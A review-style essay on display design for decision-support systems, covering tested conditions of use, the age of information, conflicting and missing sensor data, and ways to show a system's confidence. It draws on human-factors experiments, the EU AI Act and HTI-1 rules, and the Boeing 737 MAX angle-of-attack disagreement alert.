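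*Uncertainties in complex dynamic environments* (Atoyan, Robert and Duquet, 2011), a review for designers of decision-support systems, notes that automation will always give incorrect results under some conditions. It cites experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) as showing that people perform better when they know the conditions in which an automated aid is likely to make errors. In the original experiments, people who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable overall, unless the experimenters explained why it might err. But the explanation restored trust and reliance even when they weren't warranted.

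This result makes sense if the explanation was general. Knowing that a camera is less reliable in fog makes its past mistakes seem excusable, but it doesn't help the user judge the next reading unless they also know whether there is fog at the camera now. A display should therefore combine the known weakness with the present condition in a note beside the reading, such as "Fog at camera now: right in about 60% of such readings". The general warning, "Camera less reliable in fog", belongs in the manual.

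Sometimes a system is used in conditions its developers didn't test. A fire-spread model may have been tested only in winds up to 40 km/h when the current wind is 55 km/h. The system then has no measured error rate for these conditions, and any percentage it shows is a guess based on calmer days. It would be better to replace the percentage with "Wind 55 km/h. Model tested up to 40 km/h." Unlike a plain "out of range" warning, this shows the officer how far the wind is above the tested range. She would reasonably treat a wind of 41 km/h differently from one of 80 km/h.

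This check compares current values with tested ranges, and it can fail in several ways:

- Each value may be within its range although the combination is new. If developers tested strong winds only on flat ground and steep slopes only in calm weather, a strong wind on a steep slope will pass the check. Counting how many past test cases resemble the present one is more informative ("3 similar cases in the test record").
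- The system may not be able to sense the condition. A camera with a dirty lens may have no way to tell dirt from fog. The display needs a third state, "conditions not checked".
- The warning may be on most of the time. If half of all summer days are windier than the tests, users will learn to ignore it, and the remedy is to test the model in stronger winds.
- Users may take "outside tested conditions" to mean "wrong". The model could still be right at 55 km/h. The warning only removes the usual grounds for relying on it.

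Processing is also one of the conditions under which information is produced. A smoothing filter, a change of alarm threshold or a new software version can alter error rates even when the weather stays the same. Atoyan and colleagues point out that when automation only gathers and filters information, the raw data remain available and people can divide their attention between the raw and processed data. They cannot do this if the screen shows only the software's conclusion. If software concludes from a photograph that a road is clear, and the decision matters, the user should be able to open the photograph and see which version of the software analysed it.

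### Two laws about conditions of use

Legislators have started to require some of this information. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that includes some AI used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that the organizations deploying them can interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that include the level of accuracy they tested and validated the system against, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must describe how the system performs for particular groups of people.

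Article 13 is law, but providers don't have to comply with it yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The American example is a rule in the health department's HTI-1 package, published in January 2024. It requires certified health-record systems to give users access to "source attributes" for the predictive tools supplied with them. These are plain-language descriptions of things such as the tool's purpose, the data its developers used, how well it performed and whether anyone validated it elsewhere. One category, "cautioned out-of-scope use", covers the tasks, situations and populations for which the developers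 advise against using the tool. This category closely resembles the condition cue in Endsley's list.

Developers had to comply from the start of 2025, but in December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider programme of deregulation. The requirement stays in force unless a final rule removes it, so a designer who needs to comply should check whether that has happened. Hospitals have good reason to ask vendors for the same information either way.

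Neither law guarantees that the person making a decision sees the relevant condition when making it. Article 13 mainly covers what the provider tells the deploying organization, which may file the instructions where no nurse will read them. The American rule puts the description in the record system, but a user still has to open it and compare it with her patient. If the description reads "not validated in patients under 18" and the record gives the patient's age as 15, the software could make the comparison itself and show "Patient is 15. Tool not validated under 18" beside the prediction.

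These documents are most useful to a display designer as a source of data. If a vendor provides the tested ranges in a machine-readable format, not only as a PDF, the display can check every case against them.

### Age

The age of an item of information can be measured from at least three times, such as when someone observed the thing, when software processed the observation or when the screen displayed the result. Users nearly always need the time of observation, but systems often show one of the other two because those are the times of the software's own operations. Similarly, users can tell little about the age of the facts in a chatbot's answer from the time of the answer, because the chatbot's model has a training cutoff.

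This problem has been serious for pilots. Many light aircraft have a screen showing weather radar pictures that a provider sends by satellite or radio. The provider builds each picture from many ground radars, which finish their scans at different times. In 2012 the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aircraft accidents, warned pilots that the age on the screen counts from when the provider created the picture, so the weather in it is always older than the screen shows. In extreme cases the oldest part could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the displayed age. The Board's alert described two fatal accidents in which pilots had received such pictures.

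A made-up timeline shows how the gap arises:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | A radar observes the storm |
| 14:05 | A neighbouring radar finishes its scan |
| 14:08 | The provider assembles the picture |
| 14:11 | The aircraft receives it |
| 14:15 | The pilot looks at the screen |

The screen shows an age of 7 minutes, but the storm's position is 15 minutes old. If the storm is moving at 60 km/h, it is now

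$$60\ \text{km/h}\times\tfrac{15}{60}\ \text{h}=15\ \text{km}$$

from where the screen shows it. A careful pilot who corrects for the 7 minutes will move the storm 7 km in her head and still be wrong by 8 km. If she plans to pass 10 km in front of it, she will have only 2 km to spare. Her mistake comes entirely from trusting the time stamp, and no amount of skill at mental arithmetic would prevent it.

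The provider can fix this by sending the time of the oldest observation with the picture or, better, a time for each region. If the provider doesn't, the maker of the cockpit screen can at least change "7 min old" to "more than 7 min old". The corrected time should go next to the picture.

### From age to distance

The storm has a known direction, so the pilot can move it along its track. A vehicle can turn. Suppose a police helicopter lost sight of a car 12 minutes ago, and the car can do at most 40 km/h on the local roads. It may be anywhere within

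$$40\ \text{km/h}\times\tfrac{12}{60}\ \text{h}=8\ \text{km}$$

of the place where the crew last saw it. That circle has an area of about 200 km². After another 12 minutes the radius doubles to 16 km and the area quadruples to about 800 km², which is why a short delay can make a search so much harder. If the crew's last position was itself uncertain by 500 m, the radius has to include that as well. In general,

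$$r(t)=r_0+v_{\max}\,t$$

where $r_0$ is the error in the last known position, $v_{\max}$ the highest plausible speed and $t$ the time since the observation.

The circle shows everywhere the car could be, not where it probably is. If the driver picked a new direction at random every minute while driving at 40 km/h, the car would typically be only about 2.3 km from where the crew lost it (the root-mean-square distance after twelve steps of 667 m). A driver fleeing along a main road may be close to the edge. An officer setting up a roadblock needs the outer limit, including how far the car could travel during setup. If setup takes 9 more minutes, the roadblock has to be at least 14 km out. An officer with one search team would rather know where the car is most likely to be, because searching the whole circle could spread her team too thinly.

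Designers can use the same arithmetic to decide when information is too old. If a position error of 5 km is acceptable for a decision, a picture of a storm moving at 60 km/h is usable for 5 minutes, and a picture of one moving at 20 km/h is usable for 15. They can set an age limit for each item from the acceptable error and the speed.

### Time stamps, fading and growing circles

| Format | What the user gets from it | Main weakness |
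|---|---|---|
| Clock time ("14:00") | An exact time that stays true if the screen freezes | She has to subtract, and may mistake the time zone |
| Elapsed time ("15 min ago") | The age without any arithmetic | It becomes false if the screen stops updating |
| Fading | A quick impression of which items are old | She can't read an age from it, and may overlook faded items |
| Growing circle | The consequence of age for position | It depends on an assumed speed and covers other symbols |

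Time stamps should be the default, because the other formats need one as a backup. Showing both clock time and elapsed time ("14:00, 15 min ago") makes up for the weakness of each. If the screen freezes, the elapsed time will stop, but the user can still compare the clock time with her watch. The stamp should also include the event it refers to. Adding one word, as in "Observed 14:00", prevents the mistake in the cockpit example.

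Time stamps work badly on a map with a hundred symbols because nobody will read them all. Fading helps users find the old items at a glance. Chung and Wark suggest combining opacity, blurring and degraded icons to show age, position error and doubtful status together. A faint, blurred icon would look unreliable, but users might not be able to tell whether the report is old or its position is uncertain. In the same review, they note that more research is needed on showing several types of uncertainty in one display. Until that research is done, it seems wise to use fading only to show age.

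Fading would also work better in three clear steps, with a legend, than as a gradual change. If an icon fades evenly from full strength to 20% over half an hour, it will be at 68% after 12 minutes and 60% after 15, and few people could tell those apart on a sunny day. The more serious danger is that fading makes old items hard to see, although an old item can be the most important one on the map. The last known position of a missing walker, for example, shouldn't disappear because it is six hours old. The designer can keep that icon at full strength and put the age in its label.

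Growing circles help the user most, because they convert the time since the last report into the distance the object could have travelled. They suit a few moving objects whose positions matter to the decision. The display has to show the assumed speed ("up to 40 km/h"), or users won't know that the circle is too small if the car has reached a motorway. Circles around many objects soon overlap, and after an hour the police officer's circle would be 80 km across. By then a note that the position is unknown would be just as informative and hide less of the map. For the storm, it is better to move the shape forward along the track and widen it to allow for changes in speed and direction, keeping the original outline visible so that the pilot can see what the radar observed.

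Chung and Wark report that animated displays of uncertainty were generally less effective for decisions than static ones, so designers should use movement sparingly. A circle that grows by a few pixels a minute is probably harmless, but one that pulses to attract attention may not be. None of this evidence directly compares stamps, fading and circles for the same task, so a designer choosing between them should test them on the decision in question.

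All these formats start from the last report, but a long silence can have two meanings. Some sensors report every minute. Others save power by reporting only when something changes, so a six-hour-old reading from a water gauge may mean that the level has been steady for six hours or that the gauge washed away five hours ago. Pfautz and colleagues list the absence of expected information among the qualifiers of time. To make such an absence visible, the gauge can send a short "still working" signal at regular intervals, and the display can show the time of the last signal separately from the reading: "Level 2.10 m since 08:00. Gauge last in contact 13:58."

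## Showing conflicting and missing data

An officer planning an evacuation receives two reports about the south road within a few minutes. A fire crew, whose reports of this kind are right 90% of the time, says the road is open. The other report comes from a resident who also looked at the road, and residents are right 70% of the time. How far the officer should believe the crew depends on whether the resident agrees. If the software merges both reports into one line, "South road: open", she can't see whether the resident agrees.

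### What agreement is worth

Suppose the road was as likely to be open as closed before anyone reported. Suppose also that each source is equally accurate in both cases and that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by the crew doesn't make a mistake by the resident more likely. A source that is right with probability $p$ then multiplies the odds that the road is open by $p/(1-p)$ if it reports "open", and divides them by the same amount if it reports "closed". The factor is 9 for the crew and 7/3 for the resident:

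$$\text{both report open: } 9\times\tfrac{7}{3}=21 \;\rightarrow\; 95\%$$

$$\text{crew open, resident closed: } 9\div\tfrac{7}{3}\approx 3.9 \;\rightarrow\; 79\%$$

A report is more believable when two independent sources agree on it, because they are rarely wrong together. In 100 pairs of reports like these, both sources are right in 63 and both are wrong in 3. They disagree in the other 34, and the crew is right in 27 of those.

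If the officer has to choose a road immediately, she should follow the crew whatever the resident reports. But the crew makes seven of its ten errors in the 34 cases where the resident disagrees. So the officer can use the resident's report to decide when a phone call is worth making, even though it never changes her best guess.

She can't tell from "79%" alone that the sources disagree, because a single source with a 79% record would produce the same number. If she had only one source, she would look for a second, but when two disagree, she would call both people and ask which road each of them saw. If the resident was looking at the wrong road, she should raise her belief to 90%, and if the crew was, she should lower it to 30%.

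Merging measurements can hide a conflict even more completely. If the earlier pair of river gauges, with typical errors of 5 cm and 10 cm, read 2.10 m and 2.90 m, the merged level is 2.26 m. The standard formula still gives this level a typical error of 4.5 cm, because it uses only the gauges' usual errors and ignores how far apart the readings are. Two working gauges of this kind typically differ by about 11 cm, so a gap of 80 cm almost certainly means that one of them is broken, and the merged level is probably wrong despite its small stated error.

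### When one source copied the other

Two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time are right about 84% of the time when they agree. If the second source copied the first, the figure stays at 70%, because the copy agrees whether the original is right or wrong. If there is a 50% chance that the second source copied, the figure is about 75%.

A display that counts sources ("3 reports agree") overstates the evidence when the reports share an origin. It should group reports by origin, as in "3 reports, 1 original observer". Sources can also make the same error without copying each other. For example, two residents looking through the same smoke may both miss a fallen tree. The system can warn of this only if it has recorded each resident's viewing conditions.

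### Judging a source by whether it agrees with you

People also compare a source with their own opinion. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) tested whether this helps people recognize good advisers when nobody tells them the right answers. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which held more and rated their confidence. They then heard a recorded opinion from one of several virtual advisers and could revise their answer. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that first answers were right about 70% of the time.

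In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Participants trusted the more accurate advisers more, and feedback made no reliable difference. Among those without feedback, the effect of accuracy on stated trust fell just short of significance, but the more accurate advisers had significantly more influence on participants' answers.

Agreement can serve as a substitute for feedback here because it rises with accuracy. If the participant is right with probability $a$ and the adviser with probability $b$, they agree in

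$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

of cases. A participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% adviser in 62% of cases and with a 60% adviser in 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy thus shrinks to 8 points of agreement. Someone who is only guessing agrees with every adviser half the time, so simple agreement is least informative for the people who most need good advice.

The second experiment, with another 46 participants, separated agreement from accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung set how often each adviser agreed when the participant was right and when the participant was wrong. Those rates determine what a participant who starts at 70% should believe after hearing each adviser.

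| Adviser's accuracy | Agreement with participant | Belief after the adviser agrees | Belief after the adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 81% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% | 92% | 38% |
| 60% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 63% |

The adviser in the third row shares the participant's mistakes, so its agreement should make the participant slightly less confident, and its disagreement slightly more. But without feedback, participants' stated trust depended on whether advisers agreed with them. The advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on stated trust, though it had a small effect on how much participants changed their answers. Even participants with feedback gave somewhat more trust to advisers who agreed with them, although accuracy mattered more to them.

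A third experiment compared advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. Without feedback, participants put more trust in an adviser who tended to agree when they were already confident than in one whose agreement didn't depend on their confidence. With feedback, they put less trust in the adviser who tended to agree when they were confident than in one who tended to agree when they were unsure.

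Judging dots in a laboratory is very different from running an evacuation, but the same problem can arise wherever people make the same errors as a source and seldom learn who was right. If an officer and a fire-spread model both rely on the same outdated map of a valley, they will often agree, and the officer may come to trust the model because they agree. She could judge the model better from its record against real fires and a note of which map it uses.

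### AI advice that conflicts with other evidence

Few studies have directly tested what people do when an AI system's advice contradicts their other information. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six empirical studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* and found that few had deliberately created such conflicts. In the one study that introduced explicit AI errors, people's reliance on the AI fell less than their stated trust. Fike and colleagues propose structured prompts that point out disagreements, among other measures, but they ran no experiment and call for comparisons of these designs.

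*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, suggests having users compare and reconcile the outputs of several AI systems before they decide. This is also a proposal. It could work well if the systems make different mistakes, but if they were trained on much the same data, two systems that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

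Marusich and colleagues do cite experimental evidence for the related idea of delaying the AI's advice. In work by Kunar and colleagues on computer aids for visual search, people missed fewer targets when the aid showed its suggestions only after they had searched for themselves. Delay also helps to show conflict, because a person who has already recorded a judgement can see that the AI disagrees with it. A person who saw the AI's answer first may have adopted it without noticing.

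### The Boeing 737 MAX disagreement alert

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX, which has a sensor on each side of its nose to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too high, the wing loses lift. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, describes what the sensors showed in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

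Engineers had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor the day before, and the new one was off by about 21°. Their installation test didn't reveal the error. On the accident flight, the left and right readings differed by about 21° until the recording ended. Boeing had specified that an "AOA DISAGREE" message should appear when the readings differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds in flight, but it didn't appear.

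The crew did see some of the consequences. Shortly after take-off, the captain's display showed 164 knots and the first officer's 173. Their altimeters later read 340 and 570 feet. The aircraft displayed messages about both disagreements, but neither message identified the angle-of-attack sensors as the common cause.

The first officer also asked an air traffic controller what altitude the radar showed. The controller answered 900 feet, when the captain's altimeter read 790 and the first officer's read 1,040. Controllers' screens normally show an altitude that the aircraft itself transmits, so the controller's figure probably came from the same aircraft, and the pilots couldn't safely count it as an independent third reading.

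The software didn't compare the sensors either. The 737 MAX had a new function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. On each flight, MCAS used the sensor on only one side. On this flight, it acted on the faulty reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

### Why the alert was missing

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) explains why the alert was missing. Boeing had intended it to work on every 737 MAX. In May 2015, Boeing told its software supplier, Collins, that the alert could appear even when one sensor was supplying no valid data, which made the comparison meaningless. Collins changed the software to show the alert only when a separate angle-of-attack dial was on the display. The dial was optional, and fewer than 20% of the aircraft delivered before the crash had it, so the alert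 could never appear on the rest.

Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing this effect. It discovered the problem in August 2017 and decided to postpone the repair until 2020. It told neither the airlines nor the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its manuals continued to describe the alert. By the time of the crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert didn't work.

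The original fault was a failure to distinguish conflicting data from missing data. A comparison of two sensors has at least three possible results: they agree, they disagree, or the system can't compare them. An alert with only "on" and "off" can't show the third. The repair made this worse, because "off" could now also mean that the software had never made the comparison. Pilots who had read the manual would reasonably assume that no message meant the sensors agreed.

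### What investigators attributed to the missing alert

KNKT's clearest point about the alert is that its absence hindered maintenance. The previous crew had the same problems and landed safely after switching off the motor that MCAS used. They reported some of the faults, but not the angle-of-attack disagreement, because the alert for it hadn't appeared. According to KNKT, only the maintenance tasks for that disagreement would have fixed the problem. The aircraft took off again the next morning with the same sensor.

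The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also cites KNKT's conclusion that the missing alert and the lack of information about it reduced the crew's situation awareness. But the alert was only one of nine contributing factors that KNKT listed, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). KNKT also judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, and noted that neither the flight manual nor pilot training covered the system. The finding that the missing alert contributed to the crash is much weaker than a claim that a working alert would have saved the aircraft.

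Boeing and the FAA maintained that the alert wasn't critical to safety. Its checklist warned pilots that airspeed and altitude might be wrong, but listed no action for them to take. KNKT considered that the number of alerts contributed to the crew's difficulties, so another alert might have added to them. A better design would group the messages under their likely cause, for example "Angle-of-attack sensors differ by 21°. Airspeed and altitude may be wrong." It would also record the disagreement for the engineers, who have more time than the pilots to work out which sensor is at fault.

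### What a blank can mean

A fire map has the same weakness as the silent alert. A blank square can mean that an aircraft searched it and found nothing, or that nobody looked. Suppose one square in ten contains a fire and observers never report one where there is none.

| History of the blank square | Chance that it contains a fire |
|---|---|
| Searched in clear air, where observers find 90% of fires | 1% |
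| Searched through smoke, where they find 40% | 6% |
| Not searched | 10% |

All three squares look the same on an ordinary map, although the third is about nine times as likely to contain a fire as the first. Lipshitz and Strauss (1996), cited by Pfautz and colleagues, found that people cope with uncertainty partly by filling gaps in their knowledge with assumptions. A plain background makes people more likely to assume that nothing is there.

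Hatching the unsearched squares prevents this, and a lighter hatch can mark squares that observers saw only through smoke. Colouring the searched squares green would suggest that they are safe, so it seems better to leave them plain. A fire could have started since the search, so the display should also show the search time.

In a table or form, words can show why a value is missing. If a patient's potassium result is blank, the doctor may not have ordered the test, and someone has to decide whether to order it. The laboratory may still be working on it, and staff have to wait. Or the sample may have been spoiled, and someone has to take more blood. "Not ordered", "due 15:30" and "sample spoiled, repeat" take up little more room than a dash. A zero is the worst choice for a missing value because it looks like a measurement.

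Missing data can also distort a merged value. Suppose three gauges along a river read 2.0, 2.2 and 3.0 m, and the screen shows their average, 2.4 m. If the third gauge fails, the average drops to 2.1 m, and the river appears to have fallen by 30 cm. If the screen showed "2.1 m (2 of 3 gauges)", the officer could see that a gauge was missing. These failures are particularly dangerous because they aren't random. A flood is most likely to wash away the gauge where the water is highest, and the residents closest to a fire may stop reporting because they have fled.

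### Choosing what to show

The right display depends on whether the sources agree and whether a disagreement could change the decision. In the examples below, two gauges measure the river at a bridge.

| Situation | What to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The sources agree | The merged value, with the inputs one tap away | "2.12 m, 2 gauges agree" |
| They disagree, but either value leads to the same action | Both values and a small flag | "2.10 or 2.90 m, both below deck (3.50 m)" |
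| They disagree, and the action depends on which is right | Both values and a prominent flag, without a merged value | "GAUGES DISAGREE: 2.10 or 2.90 m. Deck at 2.50 m" |
| One source is missing | The remaining value, with the gap marked | "2.10 m, 1 of 2 gauges. Gauge B silent since 13:20" |

In the third case, a driver who saw only a merged level of 2.26 m would think the bridge was above water, when according to one of the gauges the deck is 40 cm underwater. If the display shows both values, she still can't tell which gauge is wrong, so the flag should link to something that could help her find out, such as a camera picture or the phone number of someone near the bridge.

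When reports in words conflict, the display can show each claim with its source and time, as in "Open (fire crew, 14:02). Closed (resident, 14:05)." Documents behind a chatbot's answer can conflict in the same way. If the software also calculates a probability, it should show the disagreement beside the number, as in "79% open, sources disagree".

### The cost of false disagreement alerts

Working sources never match perfectly, so a flag that appears at every small difference soon becomes useless. The two gauges above typically differ by 11 cm when both are working. If the software compares them every minute and flags any difference over 22 cm, chance alone will produce about 70 false flags a day. Raising the threshold to 45 cm reduces this to about one every 12 days. But if a gauge fails only once a year, about 30 of every 31 flags will still be false, and the staff may have stopped checking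 before the real failure.

Averaging over time works better than raising the threshold. If the errors are independent from minute to minute, ten-minute averages of the two gauges typically differ by only 3.5 cm. A threshold of 15 cm then produces about one false flag a year and still catches a gauge that is off by 30 cm. Averaging delays a flag by up to about ten minutes, which may be acceptable for a river but not for an aircraft. A branch caught against a gauge may disturb it for an hour, so false flags will be more common than calculated. The rules for the Boeing alert also reduced false alarms by requiring the difference to last ten seconds and ignoring the sensors while the aircraft was on the ground, where their readings are unreliable.

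Some reports appear to conflict only because they describe different things. If a crew found a road open at 13:00 and a resident found it closed at 14:00, both may be right, since it could have closed in between. A road can also be open to cars but closed to lorries. Software should therefore compare times, places and definitions before it flags a dispute. If any of these is missing, "may not be comparable" is a more accurate label than "disagree".

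## Showing noise and the system's own confidence

A rescue team flies a drone with a heat camera over a hillside at night to look for a missing walker. The screen labels a warm patch "Person, 70%". The team leader has to decide whether to send three people up the slope, but she can't tell from the label why the figure isn't higher. The image may be too grainy for anyone to make out the shape, or it may be sharp but fit a deer lying down nearly as well as it fits a person.

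Graininess is noise in the input, and the drone can reduce it by hovering and taking more frames. If the errors in the frames are independent, the typical error of their average falls with the square root of their number:

$$\sigma_n=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging 16 frames reduces an error of 2 °C in one frame to 0.5 °C. More frames won't help with the deer, because it is an ambiguity. The leader needs a different kind of evidence, from a source such as a spotlight or a loudspeaker.

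The 70% is system confidence, which combines both kinds of doubt. It helps her decide whether to send anyone, but not whether to hover or switch on the spotlight. A display reading "Person 70%, deer 25%. Image sharp" would help with both decisions.

People seem to act on this sort of difference when they can see it. In *Impact of uncertainty visualizations on multi-criteria decision-making* (Newendorp, 2024), 346 participants chose between two products using bar charts of four weighted criteria. Some also saw a recommendation that attributed the uncertainty mainly to unavailable data or mainly to unpredictable data. They asked for more information more often in the first case. This is sensible, because more research may supply missing data but won't make a random event predictable.

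### Four formats in a fighter cockpit

*Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) tested ways of showing system confidence for the US Air Force. Forty-five Air Force pilots and 45 students looked at ten pictures of an air combat display and chose one of three actions for each, such as which targets to attack. They then solved six written driving problems, such as picking a route for a driver who is late and short of fuel. A simulated expert system (a program that reasons from rules collected from experts) gave each option a probability. One group saw these probabilities as percentages, a second as "high", "medium" or "low", a third as bars and a fourth as ranks from 1 to 3. A fifth group saw no confidence information.

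People who saw the system's confidence, in any format, chose the best option no more often than people who didn't, even though they could have done well by always clicking the option with the highest figure. In the air combat task, the students chose a worse option 42% of the time and the pilots 23%. Endsley and Kiris suspect that the students, who had never flown, guessed. But guessing among three options would be wrong 67% of the time, so the students probably got some information from the pictures while making little use of the system. They may not have trusted it, or may not have cared about the result.

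The formats did affect speed.

| Format | Mean decision time |
|---|---|
| High, medium or low | 10.0 s |
| Ranks | 12.3 s |
| No confidence information | 12.9 s |
| Bars | 14.0 s |
| Percentages | 14.7 s |

Endsley and Kiris recommend categories where speed matters, and question whether designers should show probabilities at all. The response times are weaker evidence than they look, because the analysis treated 1,425 responses as independent when they came from 90 people, with only nine pilots and nine students using each format. If three people using the same format each took ten seconds longer than the rest, they would raise that format's average by almost two seconds. The order of the formats by speed is still plausible, since reading a word takes less work than comparing three percentages.

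Percentages may take the most effort to use when they are close together. Endsley and Kiris describe an experiment by Selcon (1990) in which showing probabilities sped up decisions and raised people's confidence only when the probabilities clearly differed. When they were similar, people decided more slowly than with no probabilities. That delay could be dangerous in a cockpit, but a designer may want it when someone has several days to choose between treatments shown as 48% and 46%.

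### Advice about ice

Pilots gained more from confidence information in a later simulator study. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested an aid for detecting and responding to ice on the aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw a graph of the aid's confidence in the current case and recent ones.

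*Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), a dissertation that reviews the experiment, reports that pilots without the graph made twice as many errors. They were also more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when they were busy.

The graph was useful partly because the low-confidence advice was so bad. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that high-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%. A common strategy among the pilots was to reject all low-confidence advice. If there are only two possible responses, this rule makes a pilot right in 75% of those cases without any checking, but wrong in the 25% where the advice was correct.

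McGuirl and Sarter also had the pilots watch a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and every pilot missed it. The researchers took this as a sign that the graph required no extra attention. Price objects that a task everyone fails can't show whether one display takes more attention than another. Designers therefore can't assume from this study that a busy pilot can read a confidence graph without taking attention from other tasks.

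### People who used the confidence without becoming more accurate

Tatasciore and colleagues ran an experiment with levels of confidence that were much closer together. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect it. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For 67 students, each recommendation also came with the words "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The students learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%.

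When the words indicated that the aid was only somewhat confident, the students rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. When the words indicated high confidence, they accepted more of both its right and wrong advice. These gains and losses cancelled out, so students with confidence information were no better at telling right advice from wrong than the 64 without it. They also didn't trust the aid more or find it easier to use.

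Tatasciore and colleagues cite two studies by Bartlett and McCarley (2017, 2019) with a similar result. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with an aid that expressed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39:1, or as a percentage. None of these formats improved how well people used the aid.

Price's main experiment compared ways to display an aid's confidence. Its 100 participants, aged 18 to 27, had 45 seconds to search a table of 15 prescription drug plans for the one that met several criteria. The aid suggested a plan, and they could accept it, reject it or look at other candidates first. Four groups of 20 each saw the aid's confidence (25%, 50% or 75%) in a different form: a number, a pie chart with a number, a scale with verbal labels, or a cartoon face that ranged from sad to happy. A fifth group did not see it. Price expected the labels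 and the face to work best, because people respond to feelings with little effort. The type of display had no significant effect on trust, accuracy or speed.

In one block of questions, the aid's stated confidence matched how often it was right. Participants with a display averaged 71% correct, and those without one averaged 69%. In the other block, the aid was right 67% of the time whatever confidence it showed, and participants averaged 78% with a display and 80% without one.

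Participants accepted suggestions less readily when they saw an unjustified figure of 25%, but so did participants without a display on the same questions. Something about the questions themselves therefore probably caused most of the drop, although Price concludes that the figure made people distrust good advice.

Participants in the group without a display became more willing to accept suggestions as the aid's real accuracy rose from 25% to 75%, although nothing on the screen indicated the change. They could check each suggested plan against the criteria and the table, which gave them better evidence about that suggestion than any confidence figure would.

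### How much a confidence label can add

The results look less contradictory after some arithmetic. Suppose an aid recommends one of two options. It is "highly confident" in half of its recommendations, which are right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" in the rest, which are right 60% of the time. The user also makes her own judgement, which is right with probability $a$, and her errors are independent of the aid's. When the two disagree, she does best to go with whichever is more reliable. She will then be right in

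$$\text{without the label: } \max(0.75,\,a)$$

$$\text{with the label: } \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0.9,\,a)+\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0.6,\,a)$$

of cases. If her own judgement is no better than a coin toss, she should follow the aid at both levels, and she will be right 75% of the time with or without the label. If she is right 95% of the time, she should always go with her own judgement, and the label again adds nothing. The gain is largest when she is right 75% of the time. The label then raises her accuracy from 75% to 82.5%. In general, it can help her only if her own accuracy lies between the two levels of confidence.

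The pilots in the icing study had more to gain, because the low-confidence advice was wrong so often that they could do better by doing the opposite. But a recommendation that is right 60% of the time is still worth following if the user has nothing better, so a user who rejects it just because the aid reports low confidence will lose accuracy.

Some students in the 2024 study were presumably in the range where the label could have helped, but they still gained nothing. The formula gives the most a user could gain, and people who lean towards or away from the advice without weighing it against their own judgement will gain less.

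The same label can be more useful under time pressure. Suppose the user is right 95% of the time when she checks a recommendation, but doesn't have time to check them all. With the label, she can spend her time checking the "somewhat confident" half and accept the rest, instead of choosing at random which ones to check.

| Recommendations she has time to check | Right without the label | Right with the label |
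|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 85% | 92.5% |
| All | 95% | 95% |

Tatasciore and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why experiments by Wiczorek and colleagues (2014) found a benefit when their own did not. Participants in the 2014 experiments used either graded alarms ("OK", "potentially too high", "too high") or on/off alarms while also doing a second task. The students choosing vehicles had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each mission. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the second task may not be the reason.

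For a designer, this suggests asking how far apart the levels of confidence really are, what users can find out for themselves, and how many cases they have time to check. If the levels are 78% and 72%, the display probably isn't worth building.

### Showing the system's reasons

A user who sees only the words "somewhat confident" has nothing to check. Researchers call a display "transparent" if it shows what a system is doing and why, and Tatasciore and colleagues also tested this kind of display. In half of the missions, students saw bar graphs of the scores the aid had calculated for each vehicle, with a symbol for each condition it had factored in. If the aid had not factored in rain on a route, the graph had no rain symbol, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

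With these graphs, the students accepted more of the right advice, so underreliance fell. They also decided faster and reported a lower workload and more trust. But they didn't reject any more of the wrong advice, so overreliance didn't fall.

Other research broadly supports the gain in accuracy. Tatasciore and colleagues cite reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues (2020) and van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), and a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), which they summarize as showing that transparency can make people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have also generally found better performance.

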